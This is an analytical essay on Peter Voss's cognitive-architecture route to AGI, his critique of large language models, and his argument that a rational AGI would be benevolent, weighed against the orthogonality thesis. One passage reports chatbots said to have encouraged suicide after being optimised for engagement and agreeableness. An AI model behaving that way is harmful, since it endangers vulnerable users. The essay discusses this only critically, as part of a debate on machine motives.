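# Peter Voss's Plan for Artificial General Intelligence and His Claim That It Will Be Benevolent

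## Who Peter Voss is and what he claims

Peter Voss is an engineer and entrepreneur who has worked since about 2001 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can learn and perform any cognitive task at about the level of a human. He helped choose the term AGI, and he founded and runs Aigo.ai, a small company in Austin, Texas. Throughout his work, Voss claims that the direct route to AGI is a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies the structures a mind needs, such as memory, learning, reasoning and attention, and how they work together. He also claims that an AGI will tend to be benevolent because it will be rational.

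The engineering claim sets Voss against most of the AI industry, which has bet on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which Voss wrote with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade, calls it extremely unlikely that minor enhancements will turn such systems into AGI. Voss has not softened his view since. In *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, a Boom Room interview from about spring 2026, he agreed with the neural network researcher Yann LeCun that LLMs are an off-ramp on the way to AGI, a distraction and a dead end.

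A few months later two industry leaders said nearly the opposite. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Voss's test is that an AGI should learn and carry out a novel task as easily as a human does. His usual illustration is a new hire in a call centre, who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, starts work and knows when to fetch a supervisor. Before Astra's release, he judged that the LLMs of spring 2026 fell dramatically short of this.

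In the second claim, benevolence means a stable disposition to act for the good of humans, which is more than obedience or harmlessness. Voss told Boom Room that humans' dangerous drives come from the evolutionary pressure to survive and reproduce, and that a "hyperrational" AGI would not inherently have them. But he does not treat good behaviour as automatic. In the same conversation, he said that developers must design an AGI to help humans flourish, and that a lot depends on who brings it to market. His claim is therefore about a tendency, and it leaves open how much of that tendency comes from rationality and how much from the designers.

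Voss's opponents in this argument use the terms "orthogonality thesis" and "Friendly AI". The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine could reason very well and still not care about people. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI that its designers deliberately make benevolent and that stays so. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, with which Voss has long disagreed.

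Either of Voss's claims could be true without the other. If Aigo reaches AGI first and the orthogonality thesis holds, Voss will have been right about the route but might have built something dangerous. He could also be wrong about the technology but right about machine motives, if LLMs reach AGI and turn out to be benevolent. Evidence for one claim, such as a good test score for Aigo or a good argument in ethics, therefore doesn't support the other. Voss does connect the two when he blames the harms that people attribute to chatbots, such as encouraging suicide, on systems that don't understand what they are doing and that their makers have optimised for engagement and agreeableness. On that view, greater intelligence with better design removes the problem, but this is a further premise that needs its own support.

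### From business software to Aigo

Voss came to AI from electronics. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, he moved from Germany to South Africa at twelve, worked as an electrician on diesel generating sets and rose to designing industrial electronics. In 1979 he started a company that built microprocessor control systems. Three years later he started a second, whose main product was enterprise resource planning software, which businesses use to run their accounting, purchasing and supply chains. The second company went public in 1987 with a staff of 400. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, adds that it was listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Voss sold his interest in 1992 or 1993 (the two biographies differ) and moved to the United States in 1995.

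He traces his interest in AI to his frustration that this product gave an error message or crashed whenever the programmer had failed to anticipate something. He wanted programs that could work things out for themselves, and he spent about five years studying what that would take: theory of knowledge, free will, consciousness, how children learn, how human and animal intelligence differ, and what IQ tests measure.

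One project from this period shaped his later designs. Voss told InTechnology, Intel's podcast, that he had worked in South Africa on a test of people's cognitive profiles that was meant to avoid a bias towards Western backgrounds. Putting the test on a computer convinced him that metacognition, a mind's monitoring and control of its own thinking, predicts general intelligence better than any other single dimension. He gave no figures, so his account explains why he believes this but offers little evidence for it. He now calls metacognition one of three abilities essential to human intelligence, together with forming abstract concepts and learning incrementally, in real time, from little data.

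Voss's claim about benevolence draws instead on his views on ethics. The Lifeboat Foundation says he is mainly sympathetic to Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, and has worked at length on a rational approach to ethics. He holds that people can use reason to discover the principles of living well and acting morally. Someone who believes that could easily expect a better reasoner to behave better.

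Voss started Adaptive AI (a2i2 for short) in 2001 or 2002 to turn his theory into code. He calls the cycle that followed repetitive. The team spent roughly five years on development, then commercialised the result in 2008 through Smart Action, a company that automated call centres. Voss told Boom Room that he ended up there with investors who did not share his goal of full human-level AI. He ran Smart Action until 2013, then left to start a new development company, AGI Innovations. In 2017 he founded Aigo on the prototype AGI Innovations had developed, and again came under commercial pressure.

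The best-known customer was the 1-800-Flowers group, which normally hired 3,000 temporary workers for the two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss says that Aigo automated 90 per cent of its chat support. He acknowledges that the system could not learn the job by reading the manuals, so his staff entered business rules and other knowledge by hand, which took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work for this one deployment. In *The Secret is Out*, an essay from around the end of 2025, Voss describes this as knowingly stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap". He and Jovanović had described the trap in 2023 as getting results from the programmer's intelligence rather than the machine's. By that standard, the call-centre business, which he credits with more than $100 million in enterprise revenue, shows that he can ship useful conversational software but is weak evidence that the software is on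 its way to general intelligence.

In late 2024 the company turned back to AGI and put its commercial business on hold. Voss describes a team of twelve, about half of them "AI psychologists" who write lessons and tests for the system as if for a child. He put its language and reasoning at roughly the level of a three- or four-year-old and said the team was working toward the level of a five-year-old. He also said that about 50 more people could finish the work in 18 to 24 months. In the spring 2026 interview he was looking for a financial partner for a Series A, an early round of venture capital, and thought that with the money the system would reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months.

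These forecasts are hard to score because they count from when funding arrives. Voss also believes that enough money could have produced AGI twenty years ago, so in his view the long wait reflects badly on investors rather than on the theory. A sceptic would reply that investors could judge the technology by its two commercial versions.

### Who coined "AGI"

Interviewers often introduce Voss as the man who invented the term "artificial general intelligence", and the podcast Keen On America does so without qualification. In his own account, Voss shares the credit. He and Jovanović write that around 2001 several researchers had independently decided that the time was ripe to return to AI's original aim of building thinking machines, and they agreed to write a book together. Three of the contributors, Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, then chose the term for the title. Voss recalls that they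 considered "Real AI" but found it too provocative. He liked "general" because it echoed *g*, the factor of general intelligence that psychologists infer from IQ tests.

Voss gives the year as 2002 in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, in *The Secret is Out*, and to InTechnology, but the biographies that accompany his talks and interviews often say 2001, including the one for his February 2026 FUTO talk, *Beyond LLMs*. The dates probably differ because the book project began in 2001 and the title came the year after.

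Accounts differ on who thought of the phrase. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book in "2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI". He emailed friends for something less controversial, and Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Neither this post nor Goertzel's similar account in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) mentions Voss. On another occasion, Goertzel attributed the reasoning about the *g* factor to Voss and Legg together, and guessed that each of them thinks he invented the term. The accounts can mostly be reconciled if Legg proposed the phrase and Voss took part in the discussion that settled on it.

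Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before any of the three, in a 1997 article called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He used it to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Goertzel learned of this only after he had adopted the term, and he claims credit for spreading it but not for inventing it.

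Voss helped to name AGI, though this gives him no special authority over what counts as AGI today. He and his co-authors meant the term as a protest against "narrow AI", in which people take one problem that seems to need intelligence and write a program to solve it. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. He says the intelligence belonged to the engineers. This is why his definition emphasizes acquiring knowledge over having it, and why he is unimpressed by the breadth of an LLM's existing knowledge.

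### DARPA's three waves, and Voss's reading of the third

Voss calls his approach the "third wave of AI". The label comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which described AI in three waves in 2017. In the first, people write the rules and knowledge by hand, as with Deep Blue. In the second, neural networks learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of data, as with ChatGPT. DARPA's third wave consists of systems that adapt to context.

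Equating that third wave with cognitive architectures is Voss's own idea, and he stated it more firmly as he repeated it. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, he and Jovanović first list what third-wave systems should do, including real-time learning, high-level reasoning and explaining themselves, and then call the cognitive architecture "an obvious candidate". A month later, *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives cognitive architectures as the example of the third wave, just as it gives Deep Blue for the first. On InTechnology, Voss attributed to DARPA itself the idea that the third wave starts from understanding what cognition requires.

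Adapting to context is a capability, and a cognitive architecture is one way of trying to achieve it. Experiments, rather than DARPA's label, would have to establish whether an LLM with added memory could achieve it too. The picture of successive waves also hides the fact that cognitive architectures are decades old. Voss remembers them as an active field in the 1990s and 2000s, before neural networks had their commercial breakthrough, and he and Jovanović concede that none has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide adoption or much funding. They blame designs that were too modular and inefficient and that lacked a deep theory of learning. Aigo is their attempt to do better. For example, it keeps its knowledge in one tightly integrated knowledge graph, a store of items and the labelled links between them.

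### What he has written

Voss has published essays, a book chapter and a few papers, and the two claims mostly live in different places.

- **Early essays.** Lifeboat Foundation lists these without dates. *True Morality*, *Description versus Pre-scription* and *Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality* deal with ethics, and *The Nature of Freewill* with its subject. *Why Machines will become Hyper-Intelligent before Humans do* is about machine intelligence, and another essay takes up the Singularity Institute's guidelines for building Friendly AI.
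- ***Essentials of General Intelligence*.** This is his chapter for the book that gave AGI its name. Voss dates his outline of an AGI architecture to 2002. He and Goertzel remember the book as appearing in 2005, but the reference list in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* has 2007.
- **Two papers with Jovanović.** *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (August 2023) diagnoses the field, and *Concepts is All You Need* (September 2023) sets out the Aigo design with some test results.
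- **Substack essays.** One describes INSA, the "integrated neuro-symbolic architecture" that is Voss's current name for the design. It was online by October 2025, when a blogger answered it in *INSA versus English* (2025) by asking how INSA would cope with figurative language. *The Secret is Out* gives the development plan. By spring 2026 he had also written an article arguing that virtually nobody is actually working on AGI.

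The two 2023 papers contain almost nothing on benevolence. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* imagines a million artificial cancer researchers working around the clock "with no egos to get in the way", and assumes they would want to do this work.

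## The Aigo architecture and the case against large language models

Voss's objections to LLMs depend on a particular view of how a mind stores knowledge. *Concepts is All You Need*, by Voss and Jovanović, describes the system he would build instead of an LLM.

### From features to concepts

The basic unit is a vector, a list of numbers in which each number measures one feature. A face is represented by measurements such as the distances between its parts. Actions are represented the same way, so the numbers for a ball that bounces, rolls or floats might stand for frequency, amplitude and speed. Voss and Jovanović want vectors in which every number has a label, so that the system can work out in what respect two things are alike as well as how alike they are. They call these "vectors with a schema".

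Suppose the system has a camera and a dog walks past. Low-level processing turns the image into features, and the system stores these together as a percept, or recognises them as a percept it already has. Percepts of the same dog form an entity, Rover. Rover and similar entities support the concept *dog*, which falls under the more abstract category *animal*. Further abstraction can produce concepts that no camera could detect. Voss told Boom Room that people stack abstractions on abstractions until they reach ideas such as honour, marriage and government, and that other animals can't.

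LLMs also represent words as vectors, and Voss and Jovanović credit much of their power to this. But they see three defects in an LLM's vectors. The vectors reflect which words occur together in the training text, not the features of real things. They have the same length for every concept. And they are set in training, so they don't change while people use the model. An LLM does recompute its internal vector for each word from the surrounding text, which is how it can treat a river bank differently from a savings bank. But the change doesn't outlast the conversation, and Voss cares about lasting change.

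The biggest gap in the account is how the system would learn concepts. Voss and Jovanović don't give a procedure for deciding whether Rover and another animal belong together, or which features a new concept should keep. Forming good concepts without help is arguably the hardest part of the problem, and their paper describes the result they want more than the method for getting it.

### One graph for every function

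All of this knowledge goes into a single knowledge graph held in the computer's RAM. The graph serves as the system's long-term memory, and the items the system marks as currently active serve as its short-term memory. Learning, recognition, reasoning and the control of action all read from and write to this graph. Voss and Jovanović think the separate modules of older designs cannot work because these functions interact constantly.

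Metacognition works partly through signals of surprise, certainty, confusion and boredom, which they call "cognitive emotions". Voss's undated essay *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* describes how this should work in practice. The system takes in one sentence or idea at a time and checks whether it understands the input, whether the input makes sense and whether it contradicts what the system already knows. If something is wrong, the system asks a question or looks for more information.

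Voss and Jovanović give this example: "Tina wants a dog and a cat. Actually, Tina only wants a cat." They don't print the resulting graph, but the design implies roughly how the system would build it. After the first sentence, it would find or create an item for Tina and draw two links labelled *wants*, one to *dog* and one to *cat*. After the second, it would have to recognise that "actually" signals a correction and "only" rules out the alternatives, and then remove the link to *dog*, so that the graph contains one answer when someone later asks what Tina wants.

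An LLM in the same conversation keeps both sentences in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and has to work out which of them still holds whenever the question comes up. Aigo works this out once and stores the result in its graph, which is an advantage provided it understood the correction properly. If it misread "only", it would have stored a mistake.

### The 2023 tests

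At the end of August 2023, the company tested this ability by giving 419 simple statements to Aigo, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, then asking each system 737 questions about them. Aigo began with only a few thousand general concepts, such as *person*, *animal*, *red* and *small*. An answer counted as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and right according to the correct source. Aigo scored 88.89 per cent, Claude 2 35.33 per cent and GPT-4 less than 1 per cent.

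I would put very little weight on the GPT-4 result.

Voss and Jovanović themselves write that the model could not perform the test. Its context window held 8,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The statements alone probably took up about half of that, and the earliest facts would have dropped out as questions and answers filled the rest. Claude 2's score of 35 per cent is the more informative comparison because its window of 100,000 tokens was ample for the test.

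The reported scores of 88.89 and 35.33 per cent also don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 737. For example, 655 correct would be 88.87 per cent, and 656 would be 89.01. Allowing half marks doesn't produce either score. The largest total that fits both is 702 questions, with 624 and 248 correct, so the team may have left out 35 questions. It may instead have used a finer system of partial credit. Voss and Jovanović mention neither. This wouldn't change which system scored higher, but readers can't reconstruct the scores from the published description.

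A larger problem is that the company wrote the questions and marked the answers. Voss and Jovanović argue in the same paper that an outside party should ideally design such benchmarks, because developers will otherwise drift towards testing what their system can already do. The test involved storing and revising short facts, which is what knowledge graphs are designed for. The result is decent evidence that Aigo could do this better than Claude 2 in 2023, but little evidence of how well either would handle a call-centre manual.

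The team also timed how quickly Aigo's graph could find an item, compared with Neo4j, a commercial graph database. A million searches took Aigo 446 milliseconds and Neo4j 747,017, making Aigo about 1,670 times faster. Some of the gap probably comes from the overhead of sending each request to an external database, which Voss wanted to avoid. Speed matters to his design because every function uses the graph constantly. But the speed of a search for *dog* doesn't show whether the system formed a good concept of dogs or can draw sensible conclusions about them.

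### What the tested system lacked

Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that the 2023 version handled only language, although early prototypes had vision, sound and touch in a simulated environment. It also no longer had low-level vectors built into the graph, and they still planned to add the ability to form new abstractions in real time. So the path from features to Rover to *dog* to *animal*, which is central to the theory, played little or no part in the 88.89 per cent result.

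The system also relied on hand-written rules and hard-coded functions, which the team planned to replace with structures the system could learn and change. By Voss's own standard, that score partly reflected the programmers' intelligence.

The roadmap has three stages. The team would first restore the vectors, add concept formation, teach the system to answer questions and use language well, and have it acquire knowledge semi-autonomously from several sources. Voss and Jovanović call the result "High School" level. Better vision, control of a mouse, a richer grasp of space and time, and stronger metacognition would bring it to "Graduate" level. Further gains in autonomous learning and reasoning, including reasoning about what other people think, would then make it an AGI. They think a screen, a keyboard and a mouse should be enough, without a capable body, and cite Helen Keller and Stephen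 Hawking, who did outstanding intellectual work with severely limited senses or movement.

In INSA, the current form of the design, the "neuro" part is fast, fuzzy pattern matching and the "symbolic" part is slower, step-by-step logic. Both use the same graph. Voss told Boom Room that the team had stripped the handcrafted knowledge out of the commercial system and now trains its successor on a single off-the-shelf computer. Retraining from scratch takes a few minutes to a couple of hours. After each change, the team runs more than 20,000 lines of regression tests, which check that the new version responds at least as well as the old one.

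These are useful engineering habits, but the tests are internal and Voss gave no pass rate. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* he writes that INSA has solved the main technical problems of earlier cognitive architectures, but he gives no score there either. He told Boom Room that at about the level of an eight- to ten-year-old, the system should learn largely by itself and ask only for occasional help. That is one milestone outsiders could check, and reaching it would support the case for Aigo much more strongly than any test of stored facts could.

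### Voss's objections, and how they stand in late 2026

*The 7 Deadly Sins of AGI Design* (Voss, 2024) lists seven mistakes: valuing knowledge over learning, building narrow systems, relying on human ingenuity, training everything in advance, preferring quantity of data to quality, using statistics without grounding in the world, and having no theory of intelligence. These overlap a good deal with each other and with Voss and Jovanović's earlier *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*.

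Voss's best objection is that an LLM's knowledge is fixed. Developers train the model on a large amount of data and then release it, and using it doesn't change the core model. He calls the result "frozen, read-only AI". He accepts that there are workarounds but thinks none of them solves the problem. Further training can make a model forget what it knew (catastrophic forgetting). Connecting the model to a database or web search gives it access to facts without changing what it has learned. A long context window lets the model use a user's whole history, but he argues that it easily confuses which parts still matter.

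The industry largely agrees that something is missing here. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, summarised January interviews with AI leaders including Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and listed continual learning among the things that current systems lack. Those interviews are old for this field, but the gains since then have mostly come as new models, which isn't evidence that a deployed model learns from its users. Products can keep notes about a user and feed them back in later, which may be enough for many jobs, but that is different from a model getting better at accounting because it has spent a month doing accounts.

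Voss goes too far when he says that LLMs can "never" learn incrementally as long as they use backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust a network's connections to reduce its errors. A developer can make such an adjustment after a single sentence, but it is difficult to do this thousands of times without damaging what the network already knows. Voss told Boom Room that he had co-authored a review of more than 200 papers on the problem. This is probably *Trends and Challenges of Real-time Learning in Large Language Models*, which is listed in the bibliography of a 2024 survey of the field, *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*. Two hundred unsatisfactory attempts would show that the problem is hard, but not that it is impossible. Voss would be unlikely to accept that decades of unsatisfactory cognitive architectures prove that approach impossible.

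In 2023 Voss and Jovanović wrote that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they work by correlation. Later results count against this claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments in which the player has to work out what to do, which is fairly close to the novel tasks Voss emphasises. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

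Voss could attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and which he dismisses in *All you need for Intelligence is... What?* as a route to "expensive hyper-optimized Narrow AI". He also accuses the labs of tuning their models to benchmarks. Some of that may have happened here, but such a large improvement in eight months is hard to reconcile with a fundamental inability. An objection that can explain away any score is also not very useful as a prediction.

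Voss has more support on reliability. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus point to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models and argue that combining neural networks with symbols is the most promising way forward. They defend a broad family of designs, not Aigo in particular.

Voss argues that LLMs, like Deep Blue, borrow their intelligence from their engineers, who supply prompts, added tools and endless adjustment. This criticism still has some merit. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Human choices about the setup presumably account for much of the difference, but 70.3 per cent is still a high score without that adaptation.

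Evidence from real work is more mixed. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Voss's experience was worse. In spring 2026 he put his own team's productivity gain from AI coding tools at 10 per cent if they were lucky, and blamed the novelty of their code. Both reports are consistent with a technology that is very good at some tasks and poor at closely related ones, but not with the idea that the machine contributes no intelligence of its own.

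Voss's standard of a new hire in a call centre is still harder to meet than either, because the job is long and messy and the worker has to improve at it. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode recorded in July, the host calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The experiments he discusses include a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

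Voss argues that LLMs need too much data and power. He often points out that a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words with a 20-watt brain, while an LLM needs ten trillion words or more and the industry runs on gigawatts. The difference in words is striking, but the power comparison is unfair because one data centre serves many people at once. A child also learns from years of seeing, touching and moving. Voss's objection is about efficiency, and an inefficient method can still reach AGI if someone is willing to pay for it, as companies have been so far.

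Aigo might still depend in part on the trillions of words used to train LLMs. Voss and Jovanović expect LLMs and Wikipedia to help supply the general knowledge it will need. If they do, some of what Aigo learns from its small, carefully chosen curriculum will come indirectly from that training text.

All four objections rest on Voss's belief that progress requires a theory of intelligence first. The best-known argument against this is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson." As Scientific American describes it, researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to build human insights into machines, and methods that use lots of data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed those attempts. Sutton wasn't answering Voss, and many researchers think he overstates his case. Voss could also fairly reply that he wants to build in the ability to learn, not the knowledge itself,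 but the systems he has sold so far depended heavily on knowledge that people put in by hand.

### Twenty years of forecasts

In *Job*, Dienes (April 2005) advertised for a chief technical officer at Adaptive AI. The company had spent more than three years on a proof of concept and was moving to full-scale development. It planned a team of up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists. Voss (2006) predicted AGI in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six years, or between 2009 and 2012. He was convinced that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented".

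Both dates passed. Voss then told Faggella about time-frames of 18 months and three years for near-human AGI with viable uses, though Faggella didn't regard these as conclusive. The interview, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, is undated but took place after Voss had set up AGI Innovations. His forecast in spring 2026 was again about 18 months, depending on funding.

Voss blames the delay on a shortage of funds and, as he told Faggella, "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". Both were probably real, but he knew about the need for money in 2006, and his forecast should have allowed for it. His forecasts about his rivals have a similar weakness. He concedes in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* that five years earlier nobody would have expected scaling up GPT to produce so much apparent intelligence. Since the method has already gone further than he expected, he should be less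 certain about where it will stop.

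## The argument that a rational AGI will be benevolent

In December 2005, Voss gave a lecture in Florida at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons", in which he predicted AGI within ten years. The lecture also touches on nearly every step of his case that an AGI would be good. *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* published the text the next year, alongside articles by Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006). Voss said he had no room to support his more controversial statements, and for the ethics he referred readers to his essay *True Morality: Rational Principles for Optimal Living*.

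Voss uses "optimal living" to mean maximising both the quantity and the quality of life, according to *About Peter Voss*. Ethics in this sense resembles medicine more than law, because its purpose is to identify what a person needs to live long and well. Those needs include dealing honestly with other people.

In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss accused Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, of ruling out a rationally derived morality, condemning self-interest, and confusing description (explaining why people have moral feelings) with prescription (telling them how to act). Evolution may explain why people favour their relatives, for example, but it doesn't follow that they should.

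Voss doesn't lay out the argument for benevolence step by step in the lecture or in his later interviews, and *True Morality* may defend parts of it at greater length. His claims fit together roughly like this:

1. Reason can discover moral principles, meaning principles for living well.
2. A more intelligent mind will discover and apply them better, because it foresees more of the consequences of what it does.
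3. Humans often act badly because of primitive survival instincts, which an AGI will lack.
4. An AGI will have no agenda of its own unless someone designs one into it.
5. A rational agent acts on what it knows.
6. So an AGI will tend to be moral, and good for people.

Voss states the first four steps more or less outright. He comes closest to stating the fifth when he says that virtues such as honesty and integrity are "just a by-product of rationality". Most of the dispute is about this fifth step.

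Voss's conclusion is also vaguer than the word "benevolence" suggests. He said in the lecture that an AGI with a mind of its own "may well be benign, rational, and moral", and that there was little evidence it would harm people unless someone designed it to. But benevolence requires caring about people, and a benign machine might not care about anyone. He also expected AGIs to make humans more moral by helping them think through their decisions, but a machine could give good advice without having any motives.

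Voss is more confident in some claims than others. He called the idea that AGIs have an inherent propensity to be evil "just plain wrong". He also asked whether AGIs might be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse, then said he had "a strong sense" that AGIs would improve human morals, but admitted that he had not explored the question much.

Voss returned to the link between intelligence and morality in both of his 2014 interviews with Danaylov, who titled the first "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!" The second, Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, also covered rational ethics and free will. Voss later told InTechnology that many problems with AI arise because it isn't intelligent enough, and that he was not very concerned about risk from AI directly.

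### Reason, foresight and evolved drives

If morality consists of principles for living well, reason can plausibly discover a lot of it. Whether habitual liars lose friends and customers is partly an empirical question, and a careful thinker should answer it better than a careless one. But which principles help an agent live well depends on what the agent needs, and an AGI might not fall ill, grow old or have to trust others as humans do.

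Rand saw a version of this problem in *The Objectivist Ethics*, where she asked readers to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot that nothing could affect. She argued that it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. An AGI wouldn't be indestructible, but Voss thinks AGIs are very unlikely to desire life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, because those desires come from evolution. If an AGI lacks those desires, an ethics whose whole point is to live well gives it no reason to be honest.

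Voss could answer that the AGI would learn the principles of *human* flourishing and apply them for our benefit. But it would use them that way only if it already wanted humans to flourish, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Voss illustrated the value of foresight to Pivot Point Security (2023) with the example of Amazon's Alexa listening in on private conversations. He blamed a lack of intelligence, saying that a smarter system would have known what was relevant to listen to. More generally, he argued that autonomy becomes beneficial once a system can also learn and reason, because it can then think about its actions and consider the wider context. He is right about accidents, since a system built to serve the user will do so better if it understands more. But the same understanding would also help a system built to spy.

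Human beings also provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Mindplex points out that unusually intelligent people aren't always unusually benevolent, and mentions the leaders of drug cartels. Voss can fairly reply that clever criminals still have the drives he expects an AGI to lack, but this reply also weakens his own evidence from humans. He told the colloquium that societies become more benevolent as they grow richer and meet their basic needs. An AGI without needs such as hunger would not become kinder by having them met.

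Voss's best claim is probably that an AGI would lack the drives that evolution gave humans. People fight over status, lose their tempers and take revenge in ways that look a lot like products of natural selection, and there is no obvious reason why a machine designed for call centres or cancer research should do the same. But natural selection also seems to have produced sympathy, guilt and parents' love for their children. A machine with none of these evolved traits would be neither cruel nor kind, and its motives would have to come from another source.

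Yudkowsky started from the same point but reached a much darker conclusion. In a mailing-list exchange with Goertzel, probably from early 2003, he argued that human morality contains a long "critical string" of information that won't emerge by chance. Designers would have to copy it from existing humans or recreate the conditions of human evolution to an infeasible degree of precision. He conceded that this conclusion came from unpublished theory, which his readers couldn't check, so it deserves limited weight. Voss thinks a good enough reasoner could work out morality, whereas Yudkowsky thinks morality depends on particular facts about humans that a machine would have to get from us.

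### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Suppose Voss is right and an AGI does work out what is moral. Could it know moral truths without caring whether anyone acts on them? An anthropologist can learn the etiquette of a royal court well enough to correct the courtiers and still not care whether anyone bows.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends what he named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He takes intelligence to be something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves, however well an agent pursues them. Bostrom can accept this, because a machine could be irrational in that sense and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

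Voss uses the word "rational" in two senses. If it means reasoning well about means and consequences, an AGI will presumably be very rational, but that wouldn't obviously make it honest. If it also includes caring about the right things, a rational AGI will be moral by definition, but it's an open question whether a very capable machine would be rational in that sense. Voss himself distinguishes description from prescription. The claim that a rational agent *ought* to act morally is a prescription, while his argument requires a prediction that an AGI will act morally.

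Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends the thesis in more detail. One of its arguments is roughly that people could use a superintelligent adviser that only answers questions to pursue a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Someone could ask it which action would lead to the most paperclips, have a simple machine carry out the answer, and repeat. Together, the adviser and the machine would pursue paperclips very effectively. Anyone who still denies the thesis, and claims that no superintelligent system could pursue such a goal, has to explain why the adviser couldn't answer a factual question.

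This is a strong argument that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but Voss claims only that AGIs will tend to be benevolent. Nearly every AGI that people actually build could still be benevolent. He can't, however, infer good motives from intelligence alone. He has to explain why the way people build and teach AGIs would produce good goals, which is as much an engineering question as a philosophical one.

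Some philosophers have tried to defend the inference from intelligence to good goals. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that people who fear superintelligence rely on two notions of intelligence at once. They need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, to explain how a machine could outwit humanity. But they need a narrower, instrumental kind to explain how it could keep a stupid goal. A machine with general intelligence might question whether a goal such as making paperclips is worthwhile.

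Another argument combines moral realism, the view that there are moral truths a good reasoner can find, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If both are true, a superintelligence seems bound to be moved by morality, which is close to what Voss needs.

Leonard Dung answers both arguments in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). He argues that the appeal to reflection misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A machine may be able to think about its goals, but it has to evaluate them by some standard, and making paperclips may be a good goal by the standard it already has. He also thinks people misunderstand what internalism implies. One way to see the problem is that internalism restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine that could predict which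 acts are right but felt no pull towards them would be no less capable, even though it would not be making moral judgements in the internalist's sense. And even a real moral motive can be outweighed by other motives. Dung adds that the current state of AI research gives further reason to think a superintelligence could have bad goals.

Like Bostrom and Armstrong, Dung is answering a general view that Voss shares, not Voss himself. He seems right that better reasoning does not guarantee good motives, but his reply leaves open whether it makes them more likely. Peter Singer is the best-known philosopher to suggest that it might.

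In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer wrote that if beings who reason very well are better able to take an impartial ethical stance, there is some reason to believe that superintelligent beings will do the most good they can, even if we make no special effort. The background is an argument he developed with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, so the strength of those feelings is poor evidence that they are correct. The thought that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is harder to explain that way, and looks more like something people reached by reasoning. A mind without the evolved feelings might find that thought easier to accept.

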